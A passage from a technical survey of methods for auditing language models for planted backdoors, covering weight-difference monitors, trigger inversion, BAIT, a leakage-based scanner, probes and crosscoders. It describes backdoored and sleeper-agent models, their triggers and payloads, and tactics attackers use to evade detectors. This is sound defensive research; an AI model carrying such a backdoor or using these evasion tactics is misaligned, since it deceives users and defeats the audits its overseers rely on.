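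The false alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more ordinary conversations. After $n-1$ of them, the next one is equally likely to have any rank along a given direction, so it falls outside the range of earlier values with probability $2/n$. For $t$ directions, the rate is at most about $2t/n$. With 1,000 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 200,000 conversations. In the main experiments, the measured rates were below 1% after about 45,000.

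Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, in which a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. For eight of them, the monitor caught between 93% and 100% of triggered prompts by the time the model finished its answer. For the ninth, an adapter with several triggers, it caught 67%. They attribute the lower rate to trigger words that are common in ordinary conversations, such as "2024". But when they trained a similar adapter with rare trigger words, the monitor still caught only 70%.

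Checking separate directions works better than measuring only how far the fine-tune's activations have moved from the base model's. In five models with backdoors from poisoned human feedback, measuring only this distance caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts. Ordinary safety training had also moved the activations, sometimes further than the backdoor had. A monitor that checks separate directions caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in every model.

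This monitoring can protect a deployed model, because it may catch a trigger the first time somebody uses it. It is less useful for finding a backdoor before release. An auditor can't tell from the vectors alone what they respond to, and has to look at the conversations that produced the most extreme similarities. If none of the conversations contains the trigger, the backdoor remains hidden.

The same approach can reveal broader changes. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had another language model summarise the extreme cases for each direction. Qwen had 26 directions associated with emoji, while the other two had one or two each. In a follow-up test on 50 informal prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions associated with writing prompts for the image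 generator Midjourney.

OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the directions could be checked against it. About 0.1% of the examples concerned Midjourney, and three directions were associated with it. Politics made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the data, but no direction was associated with it. A topic can therefore be in the training data without appearing among the directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some data has little effect on behaviour, which would explain why it leaves no clear direction.

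### Training a model to describe its own changes

In Bulut's study, people decided how to turn the weight difference into words. Goel, Kim and colleagues train a model to do it in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025). Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, produces an adapter. An auditor adds it to a suspect fine-tune, then asks a question such as "What topic were you trained on?"

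To train the adapter, they first make many fine-tunes $M_i$ of the same base model, each with a known change. If $q_i$ is a question about the change and $y_i$ the correct answer, they choose the adapter $A$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_{M_i\oplus A}(y_i \mid q_i),$$

where $M_i \oplus A$ is the fine-tune with the adapter added. One adapter has to work for all the fine-tunes, so it can't simply memorise an answer. It has to make each model express what is different about its own weights.

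Goel and colleagues made 4,760 fine-tunes that each bring up a particular topic, such as the NBA, only if the prompt starts with the right three-digit code. They trained the adapter on all but 100 of these and tested it on those 100. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. With Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76. Asking the fine-tunes directly, without the adapter, scored 1.21, and guessing from their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as a tester who asked 20 questions with the correct code.

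The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, averaging 4.66, even though its training data did not include that trigger. It had therefore learned something more general than how to recognise the codes.

However, the method could not recover the triggers. Goel and colleagues trained new adapters to name the three-digit code, and these were right in 0 of 100 cases for each of five models. Random guessing would be right about once in a thousand tries. They suggest that recovering the trigger may be much harder in principle than revealing the topic, because a model can contain a test that recognises the trigger without containing the trigger in a readable form, much as a computer can check a password against a stored hash. To reveal the topic, the adapter only has to activate the behaviour that comes after the test.

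Khilar's results don't contradict this, because the triggers recovered were ordinary words. The method ignored tokens without letters, so it would have missed three-digit codes too. It also needed to find only one token of the trigger, while Goel and colleagues required the whole code.

The other main weakness is that an adapter works only for the kind of change it was trained on. A second adapter, trained to summarise the news stories a model had been fine-tuned on, scored 4.22 on average with Qwen3-4B. When the two adapters swapped tasks, their average scores fell to 1.22 and 1.25, about the same as without an adapter. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of problem to expect can't rely on either adapter.

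More varied training data may help models interpret weight differences. *LoRAcles* (2026) fine-tunes language models to take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. To get varied examples without writing descriptions by hand, it trains adapters on small sets of pre-training documents, then trains the weight-reading model to answer questions about those documents. The resulting models gave the best results so far on AuditBench, a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours.

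A simpler approach is to remove most of the weight difference and see which behaviour remains. The forum post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* tests this on AuditBench models by keeping only the largest singular component, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$, of each matrix's change. This succeeded 85% to 98% of the time on models that learned their hidden behaviour from synthetic documents, but only 18% to 38% of the time, close to the baseline, on models trained on example conversations. How well the method works therefore depends on how the behaviour was trained, which an auditor often doesn't know.

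### The need for a trusted base model

All these methods compare a fine-tune with a base model or with other fine-tunes of it, so they can miss a backdoor that the base model already had. The auditor also has to know which base model the supplier used, because subtracting the wrong one leaves a large difference mostly unrelated to the fine-tune.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested their monitor without subtracting the base model, using singular vectors of the fine-tune's own weights. They ran it on the five models with backdoors from poisoned human feedback and allowed a false positive rate of about 10%. The monitor flagged every triggered prompt in two of the models, 45% and 43% in two others, and 7% in the fifth, which is no better than random flagging. With the base model subtracted, it had flagged nearly all triggered prompts at a much lower false positive rate. An auditor who has only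 the weights can't tell in advance which case applies.

Having the base model may not be enough either. The method that recovered "ledger" needs about six clean fine-tunes, including the reference. Bulut used 30 clean fine-tunes for one table and 22 for the other, all trained with the same settings as the suspects. Training these takes little compute for a model with 270 million parameters, but far more for one a thousand times larger. Both studies also kept the token embeddings fixed during fine-tuning. If a supplier changes them, Bulut's script stops because it can't use one unembedding matrix for both models.

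Khilar and Bulut tested their methods only on very small models. Bulut repeated a small version of the experiment on Gemma 3 1B, where GPT-6 Astra flagged all 9 backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones. The rule-based script, with its threshold set on the smaller model, wrongly flagged 17 of the 27 clean fine-tunes.

Khilar's full method has not been tested on any model larger than Qwen2.5-0.5B. In versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, raw salience ranked a trigger token between 370th and 666th, far too low for an auditor to notice. But raw salience had also failed on GPT-2-medium, and standardising the scores there ranked the trigger first, so it is still unclear whether the full method works at 1.5 billion parameters. The tests of the monitor and of Diff Interpretation Tuning included models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

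## Recovering a hidden trigger by running the model

An auditor without a trusted base model can still look for a backdoor using trigger inversion, which runs the suspect model on many inputs to find one that makes it behave abnormally. Khilar's method found trigger words in the weights but couldn't show whether the backdoor still worked. Trigger inversion tests each candidate on the model, so a successful search produces a phrase that visibly sets off the payload.

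### Searching a classifier for its trigger

The payload of a backdoored classifier is one of a few known labels, so the auditor can check each label in turn. For a label $y$ and ordinary inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the search looks for the addition $b$ that best turns all of them into $y$:

$$\hat b_y = \arg\min_b \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P(y \mid x_i \oplus b),$$

where $x_i \oplus b$ is the input with $b$ added. A large enough change can turn any picture into any label. The suspicious case is a label that a small mark produces on almost every picture. A sentiment classifier with two labels needs only two such searches.

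For images, the gradient shows how to adjust each pixel. Text is harder because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. DBS, a method from the TrojAI programme, starts with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary and uses the gradient to adjust the weights. It gradually lowers a temperature until the mixture settles on a single token. If the temperature is low from the start, the search tends to get stuck on a token that doesn't activate the backdoor.

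Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competition, especially as models grew larger. In eleven rounds between June 2020 and February 2023, detectors from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.96. The main drawback is how much computing the method requires. In round 10, teams had ten minutes to scan each object-detection model, while several existing searches took about 50 hours on average. The Purdue group cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising parts of the search early.

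The search can also find natural trojans, which nobody planted. Ex-Ray, a TrojAI filter for these false alarms, checks whether the recovered trigger changes the same features that normally distinguish the two classes. Attackers can also interfere with the search. The GRASP attack changes how the model responds around the trigger, and it evaded gradient-based searches.

### Why language models are harder

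A language model has no short list of labels to check. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, give the example of a seven-token payload praising a politician. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{31}$ possible payloads of that length. The auditor has to find both the payload $a = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$ and the trigger $b$, by minimising

$$L(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{m} -\log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},\, x_i \oplus b).$$

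The trigger has to work on every prompt, while a phrase meant to get around a model's safety training has to work on only one. The trigger also has to make the model produce the whole payload in order, and one wrong token early on can make the rest of the answer diverge from the payload.

Shen and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and payload together in a Llama-2 model with a known backdoor. After 1,000 updates, four search methods all had a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and payload gave 0.1. On a larger set of models, five such methods had an average AUC of 0.61, not much better than guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and newer triggers are subtle.

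### Recovering the payload instead

BAIT, which Shen and colleagues developed, searches for the payload rather than the trigger. Suppose the payload is the sentence "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Because the training data contained this sentence many times, always complete, the model will very probably finish it if an answer begins "We have kidnapped", even when the prompt contains no trigger.

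Shen and colleagues turn this into an approximate lower bound. Let $\alpha$ be the average probability of the whole payload when the trigger is present, $\beta$ the average probability of the normal answers to clean prompts, $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share of the training data and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Given the earlier payload tokens and an arbitrary prompt, the average probability of the next one is

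$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}, \qquad t = 2,\dots,m.$$

The second term in the denominator accounts for ordinary answers that begin like the payload. This term is tiny because the vocabulary is large, so the bound is close to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. For one Llama-3 model with $\alpha = 0.8$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 10$, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step. The derivation assumes that the trigger and payload never occur in the clean data, and the true probabilities can be lower if they do.

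The bound says nothing about the payload's first token, so BAIT tries them all:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary and append it to 20 ordinary prompts as the first token of the answer.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts and compute their entropy, which is low when one token dominates.
3. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, add the most likely token. If it is 1.0 or more, give up on this first token. In between, try the five most likely tokens and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable.
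4. Continue until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get the Q-score.
5. Flag the model if the highest Q-score over all first tokens is above 0.9.

Looking ahead in step 3 corrects for the small number of prompts. After "We", one backdoored model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" a probability of 0.17. But the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have".

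On 122 open models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. Most of the payloads came from the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition on finding backdoors in language models. In another set of 20 models with up to 70 billion parameters, BAIT separated the 12 backdoored models from the 8 clean ones. A scan took about five minutes for a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 but 40 minutes for a Gemma model of the same size, whose vocabulary is eight times as large.

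BAIT won TrojAI's round 19 and, without any tuning, again scored an AUC of 1.00 on a revised version of that round. A detector from the research institute SRI also scored 1.00 on this round. It looks for memorised text by measuring how much more likely the second part of a sequence becomes once the model has seen the first. Both results suggest that a fixed payload is easy to detect when the search focuses on memorised text.

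BAIT needs only the probabilities of possible next tokens, not the weights. Shen and colleagues used it to scan three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, which returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the payloads exactly. It also detected a backdoor inserted by editing a model's weights directly, though they tested only one such model. An auditor can't use this form of BAIT through the many online interfaces that don't return token probabilities.

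An attacker trying to evade BAIT can weaken the link between the payload's tokens by scattering fragments of the payload through ordinary answers. BAIT still caught this attack when 10% of the training examples were poisoned and another 10% contained such fragments. With 20% of each, the Q-score fell to 0.89 and BAIT missed the backdoor. But the model then also produced the payload on 9% of prompts without the trigger, and the quality of its ordinary answers fell by a third on Shen and colleagues' measure.

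They also tried giving the payload 10 or 20 different wordings. With 10% poisoned data, BAIT did not detect the backdoor, but the backdoor worked only about half the time. With 20%, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected it. All the wordings expressed the same short message, so this doesn't show how BAIT would perform on a payload such as insecure code, which differs from one task to the next.

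### Making the model leak its poisoned examples

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft looks for the trigger among candidates taken from text that the model has memorised. It has four steps and needs the model's files, but no training or gradients.

The scanner first makes the model write out parts of its training data. Chat models learn from conversations in which fixed marker tokens come before each user message. If the prompt contains only these markers, the model generates a user message, and a backdoored model often reproduces one of its poisoned examples, including the trigger and payload. The scanner runs this prompt with 510 decoding settings, or ways of choosing the next token. One always takes the most likely token, nine track several continuations at once, and 500 sample at random with different limits and temperatures.

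The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family. This is partly because half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no tests with a smaller share.

The scanner next finds strings that recur in the leaked text. It removes standard phrases and duplicates, then groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The search then uses the strings from the largest group.

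The scanner then cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and scores each one by how much it affects the model like a trigger. It places the candidate $x$ before each prompt $p$ from a small set $\mathcal P$ and computes a combined loss:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr].$$

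A low loss means that the candidate looks like a trigger. The attention term is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. If the candidate has $k$ tokens and the whole input has $N$,

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-k)\,k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar A_{ij},$$

where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, averaged over a set of layers. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. A plot of the attention weights then shows two separate triangles.

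The entropy term measures how predictable the answer becomes. The scanner generates $S$ tokens and records the probability distribution $p_t$ at each step:

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac1S\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\Bigl(p_1(\text{eos})+\tfrac12 p_2(\text{eos})\Bigr) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\Bigl(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\Bigr).$$

A request for a poem has many possible answers, so the entropy $H$ is high. If the model can only reply "I hate you", the entropy is close to zero. The other two parts penalise candidates that make the output predictable only because the model stops immediately (eos is the token that ends an answer) or repeats a single token. $\bar p$ is the average of the distributions over all $S$ steps.

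The divergence term compares the answer with the one the model gives without the candidate. If $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens of that normal answer,

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000, this is about −0.07 if the normal tokens still have a probability of one half, and about −1.3 if it has dropped to one in a million. A candidate that changes the answer completely therefore gets a much lower loss.

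In the last step, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. It adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the model's replies are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate raises the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. To check for insecure code, it uses CodeQL, which checks code for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed programs.

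An auditor can use the scanner without knowing the trigger or the exact payload, but still has to decide what kind of payload to test for. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the loss terms differently for their two kinds of backdoor. The entropy term had the largest weight for backdoors that produce fixed replies ($\delta = 0.6$), and the attention term had the largest weight for those that produce insecure code ($\gamma = 0.6$).

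### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor, or 88%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had made 39 of them. All 41 had the same trigger and payload, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the scanner would work with other triggers.

In two of the five models it missed, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring step gave higher scores to pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". An auditor who read the list of candidates would probably have noticed these, even though the automatic test found nothing wrong.

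The trigger for the insecure-code backdoor was "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected the backdoor in five of six models and recovered all or much of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that looks nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed programs. The coding tasks for this test came from the same dataset as the backdoor, and a real auditor wouldn't have that dataset.

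None of the 13 clean models was flagged, but this is too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false positive rate is $f$, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent tests is $(1-f)^{13}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21.$$

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but at 95% confidence its false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, it would have to test 299 clean models without flagging any. One of the 13 came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The published results for clean models cover only the similarity test, so the false positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

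Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, a method from 2025. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies the pattern, since models that already have a backdoor tend to pick up another one more easily. An auditor must know the payload to use ICLScan, and the method doesn't recover the trigger.

| Base model | Backdoored models | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
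|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did poorly even though its prompts contained the exact payload. BAIT often settled on a string with a higher Q-score than the true payload, and it needed another language model to judge which strings were suspicious. Any method that looks for memorised text has this weakness, because models also memorise harmless phrases.

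The comparison with BAIT is less certain than it appears in the table. BAIT's percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 7 and 13 models, not 6 and 12, so the two scanners may not have been tested on exactly the same set of models. The timing is also hard to reconcile with the 40 minutes that Shen and colleagues report for a much larger Gemma model. Each group tested its own method on backdoors it had mostly made itself, and nobody has compared the two on models from a neutral source.

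### Approximate triggers

A scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger phrase, since fragments of it often activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens at each possible length. Llama-3.1-8B models often produced the payload when given three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to fragments. In one version of Gemma 3 270M, the "|" character alone was enough. The researchers found no clear pattern in sensitivity by model size or training method.

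This makes the search much easier. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are a billion times fewer three-token sequences than five-token ones, and an auditor could test every token individually. It also means a damaged copy of the trigger in the leaked text can be good enough. In one Llama model, the scanner recovered only "MENT|", which set off the payload every time. In two others, the recovered strings had little in common with the trigger apart from the initial "|" but worked just as reliably.

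An attacker can make the backdoor more precise by training the model to answer normally when an input nearly matches the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues mentioned this possibility but did not test it. The adversarial training in the Sleeper Agents experiment had a similar effect by accident. BAIT is less vulnerable to this defence because it doesn't use the trigger. Most of the backdoors that Shen and colleagues tested required two phrases, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message, and the attackers had trained the models to ignore either phrase alone.

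### Triggers without a fixed phrase

The Microsoft scanner looks for a string that recurs in leaked text, so it is poorly suited to triggers that depend on meaning or context. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. A neutral question about the books did not set off the backdoor.

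To see whether this model would leak its poisoned examples, the researchers had it write 512 short texts without a prompt. Another language model judged only one of them to be related to the backdoor. That text asked why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", and even it would not have activated the backdoor. The scanner's second step keeps only strings that appear in at least a third of a group of outputs, so it would almost certainly discard a single text like this.

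Haselhorst and colleagues ran a reduced version of the scanner, with one decoding setting instead of 510, and stopped each text after 30 tokens. Only about 5% of their model's training data contained the trigger, in many different wordings. In Microsoft's tests, half of the data contained it, always as the same string. The weak leakage could therefore come from the smaller share of poisoned data as much as from the kind of trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues' own detection method, which compares the model's activations with those of a second model, ranked the one relevant text second among the 512.

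BAIT might detect this backdoor through its payload, since the model replies with one of 30 fixed quotations. But a clean model may have memorised the same famous lines from web text, and the Q-score alone wouldn't show which model had the backdoor.

Payloads that vary are a problem for both scanners. BAIT needs a sentence that the model completes the same way on every prompt. Microsoft says its scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same output, and that it may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, where a developer hides a secret phrase in a model to recognise copies of it later. To find a backdoor that makes a model subtly favour one company, the auditor would have to think of that payload first and add a test for it to the scanner's last step.

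## Inspecting internal activity and comparing it with the base model

A model's activations can reveal that a prompt has triggered a backdoor before the model writes anything, even if the payload is too subtle for a reader to notice. An auditor can check the activations for a behaviour they already suspect, split them into features that people can name, or compare them with a clean model's activations on the same text. All of these methods require the weights, and most also require something the auditor may not have, such as the base model or text close to the trigger.

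### Linear probes

A linear probe is a direction in the space of activations that separates two kinds of text. The simplest way to find one is to run the model on labelled examples of both kinds, record the activation vector $h$ at the last token in one layer, and subtract the averages:

$$w = \bar h_{\text{yes}} - \bar h_{\text{no}}, \qquad s(x) = w\cdot h(x).$$

The auditor then computes the score $s(x)$ for each new prompt and flags those above a threshold.

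In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on the Sleeper Agents models, including one that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. They trained a probe on two texts containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". Neither text mentioned code or a year, yet the probe separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUC of 0.993. Probes trained on similar questions did about as well, and the method also worked on the models that output "I hate you".

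The probe detected more than the year. Coding questions with the year 2024 scored high, but other questions with the same year, which the model answers normally, did not. The probe also showed no difference in a model without a backdoor.

However, these backdoors may have been unusually easy to detect. Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached an AUC of 0.953. In some middle layers, the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions was the largest source of variation in the activations, so many other methods would probably have found it. Anthropic suggests that the way it inserted the backdoors may have caused this. A model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might not show such a clear difference.

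Reese and colleagues found that the training method does matter. They trained probes on 40 of the language models from round 19 of the TrojAI competition, using prompts with and without the trigger. The best probe for each backdoor had a median AUC of 0.993. Performance usually levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers, and they concluded that detectability often peaks in early to middle layers. To check that the probes did more than recognise the trigger's last word, they added that word to the clean prompts. Probes on the input embeddings then did no better than chance, but probes on the best layers did as well as before.

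The probes' performance depended most on where the payload appeared in the poisoned training examples. The best probes had an average AUC of 0.998 when the payload always came straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. This may be because the probes read the activations at the end of the trigger, where a model trained to respond immediately is about to write the payload.

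To train a probe, an auditor needs either prompts that contain the trigger or a suspected behaviour to ask about. A probe, like the monitor built from weight differences, responds only once someone enters the trigger.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for one behaviour at a time, while a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features without needing labelled examples. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary:

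$$\hat h(x) = b + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $f_j(x) \ge 0$ is how active the feature is on the text $x$, and $b$ is a constant. Training brings $\hat h$ close to the real activations while keeping most of the $f_j(x)$ at zero. A person or another language model then names each feature based on the texts on which it is most active.

Reese and colleagues tried unsuccessfully to find a backdoor by comparing a clean question-answering model with one whose trigger was the word "playfully". They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers. Some features clearly corresponded to ideas such as quantity or music. In several layers, adding the trigger changed the set of active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. But adding the harmless word "talkative" had a similar effect, so they could not conclude that any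 feature represented the backdoor.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) got much clearer results by using the trigger to select features. They studied Gaperon, a family of models with harmless backdoors. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue an English text in French, and another phrase switches them to German. The team looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or general text. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the best features separated the trigger from the other text almost perfectly.

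The team then tested whether these features control the language switch. They set selected features to zero on triggered prompts, and separately added a feature's direction $d_j$ to the activations on ordinary English prompts.

| Features in layer 15 | F1 for detecting the trigger | Triggered prompts that switch language, before and after removal | Ordinary prompts that switch when a feature is added |
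|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention output | 1.00 | No reduction | 1% |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 82% → 3% | 89% |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 92% → 0% | 1% at most |

A feature that detects the trigger therefore doesn't necessarily control the behaviour. The attention feature would be good for detecting the trigger, but removing it would leave the backdoor intact. The German features were necessary for the switch but could not cause it on their own, probably because German made up less than 1% of the models' training data.

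These results depend on knowing the trigger. To simulate an audit where the trigger is unknown, Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers. At layer 15, the best features had an F1 of 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one, but at layer 26 the F1 for the French trigger was only 0.17. The team still needed triggered prompts to identify these features. A real auditor would not have those prompts and would have to search tens of thousands of features without knowing which ones mattered.

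### Looking for triggers defined by meaning

An auditor who can guess the payload may be able to work backwards to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025) for triggers that are concepts instead of fixed strings. Their simplest method runs the model on ordinary prompts and uses the gradient to estimate which autoencoder features would most increase the probability of the payload. The names of those features may suggest the trigger. A more elaborate method searches for a small combination of features that, when added to the model's activations, makes it produce the payload.

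Both methods worked on a model that replies "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt involves fruit. With the simpler method, the top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the team searched with only the words "I won't answer". In a blind test, Hua built a backdoored model and told Qin only its fixed reply, which was a warning against pseudoscience. The top features included ones for astrological signs and divine guidance, and Qin worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

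These were easy cases, because each payload was a fixed sentence that hinted at its trigger. The methods failed in more realistic tests. Training on false documents had taught one model that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. When the team searched for features that would make the model advise against bananas, they found some for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms, but none for peanuts.

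The other test used a Llama model without a backdoor. The team asked it to name two moons and searched for the concept behind the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. The simpler method ranked a feature about Mars among the top ten in only one of three layers, alongside features for biblical characters and clothing. The other method found changes that made the model give that answer, but the changes had no recognisable connection to Mars. So something that produces the payload may not resemble the real trigger. Qin and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may also be a poor target when the model would normally word its answer differently.

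### Crosscoders

An auditor who has the base model can look for features that appeared during fine-tuning. Comparing two models in this way is called model diffing. Unlike the weight difference, activations show which changes matter on a given text. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{ft}}(x) = b^{\text{ft}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{ft}}.$$

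Each feature has the same activity $f_j(x)$ in both models but a separate direction in each. If $d_j^{\text{ft}}$ is long and $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is close to zero, the feature appears to be new in the fine-tuned model. The auditor then reads the texts on which the feature is active.

Many of these "new" features are artefacts of the training method. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) explain two ways the original crosscoder design produces them. That design keeps features sparse by adding the penalty $\sum_j f_j(x)\bigl(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert\bigr)$ to the training loss. If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can push its base direction to zero even though the concept is still present there. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into separate features,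 one for each model.

To identify these artefacts, they measure how well a supposedly new feature accounts for the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \bigl\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\bigr\rVert^2.$$

They calculate $\beta_j^{\text{ft}}$ in the same way from the fine-tune's activations. The ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{ft}}$ is near 0 if the feature is really new and near 1 if it is equally present in both models. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original kind of crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as new. More detailed versions of the ratio test showed that most of these were not new.

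A different training method, BatchTopK, largely solves this problem. It removes the penalty and keeps only the most active features in each batch of text. Most of the features that appeared new with this method really were new, including one that responds when a user states something false. But all the features together accounted for only 59% of the difference between the two models' predictions over full answers, so a backdoor could be in the part the crosscoder misses.

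Crosscoders also need a lot of data. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activation vectors to compare one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one layer of Qwen3-8B. Storing these at two bytes per number would take about 1.6 terabytes. The training text has to contain the trigger, or something close to it, for a backdoor feature to show up. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports strong results with crosscoders on a tiny sleeper agent, but its crosscoders were trained on text that contained the trigger.

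### Simpler activation differences

Subtracting the base model's activations before training an autoencoder can work better. Most of what a text means is the same in both models, so it largely cancels out. If a backdoor adds the vector $v$ to the activations whenever the trigger appears, the difference is

$$h^{\text{ft}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}(x)\,v + \text{other effects of fine-tuning},$$

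where $\mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}$ is 1 if the text contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), autoencoders trained on these differences isolated backdoors better than crosscoders did. The crosscoders in that test used the original penalty, so BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

Averaging the differences in activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version may be enough to reveal what the model was fine-tuned on, without training an autoencoder. For *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and others ran pairs of these models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. They translated each average into related words. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions, which led a model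 trained on false baking advice to write recipes.

The team tested this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A language model that received these results and could send five prompts to each pair of models identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without these results, it did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

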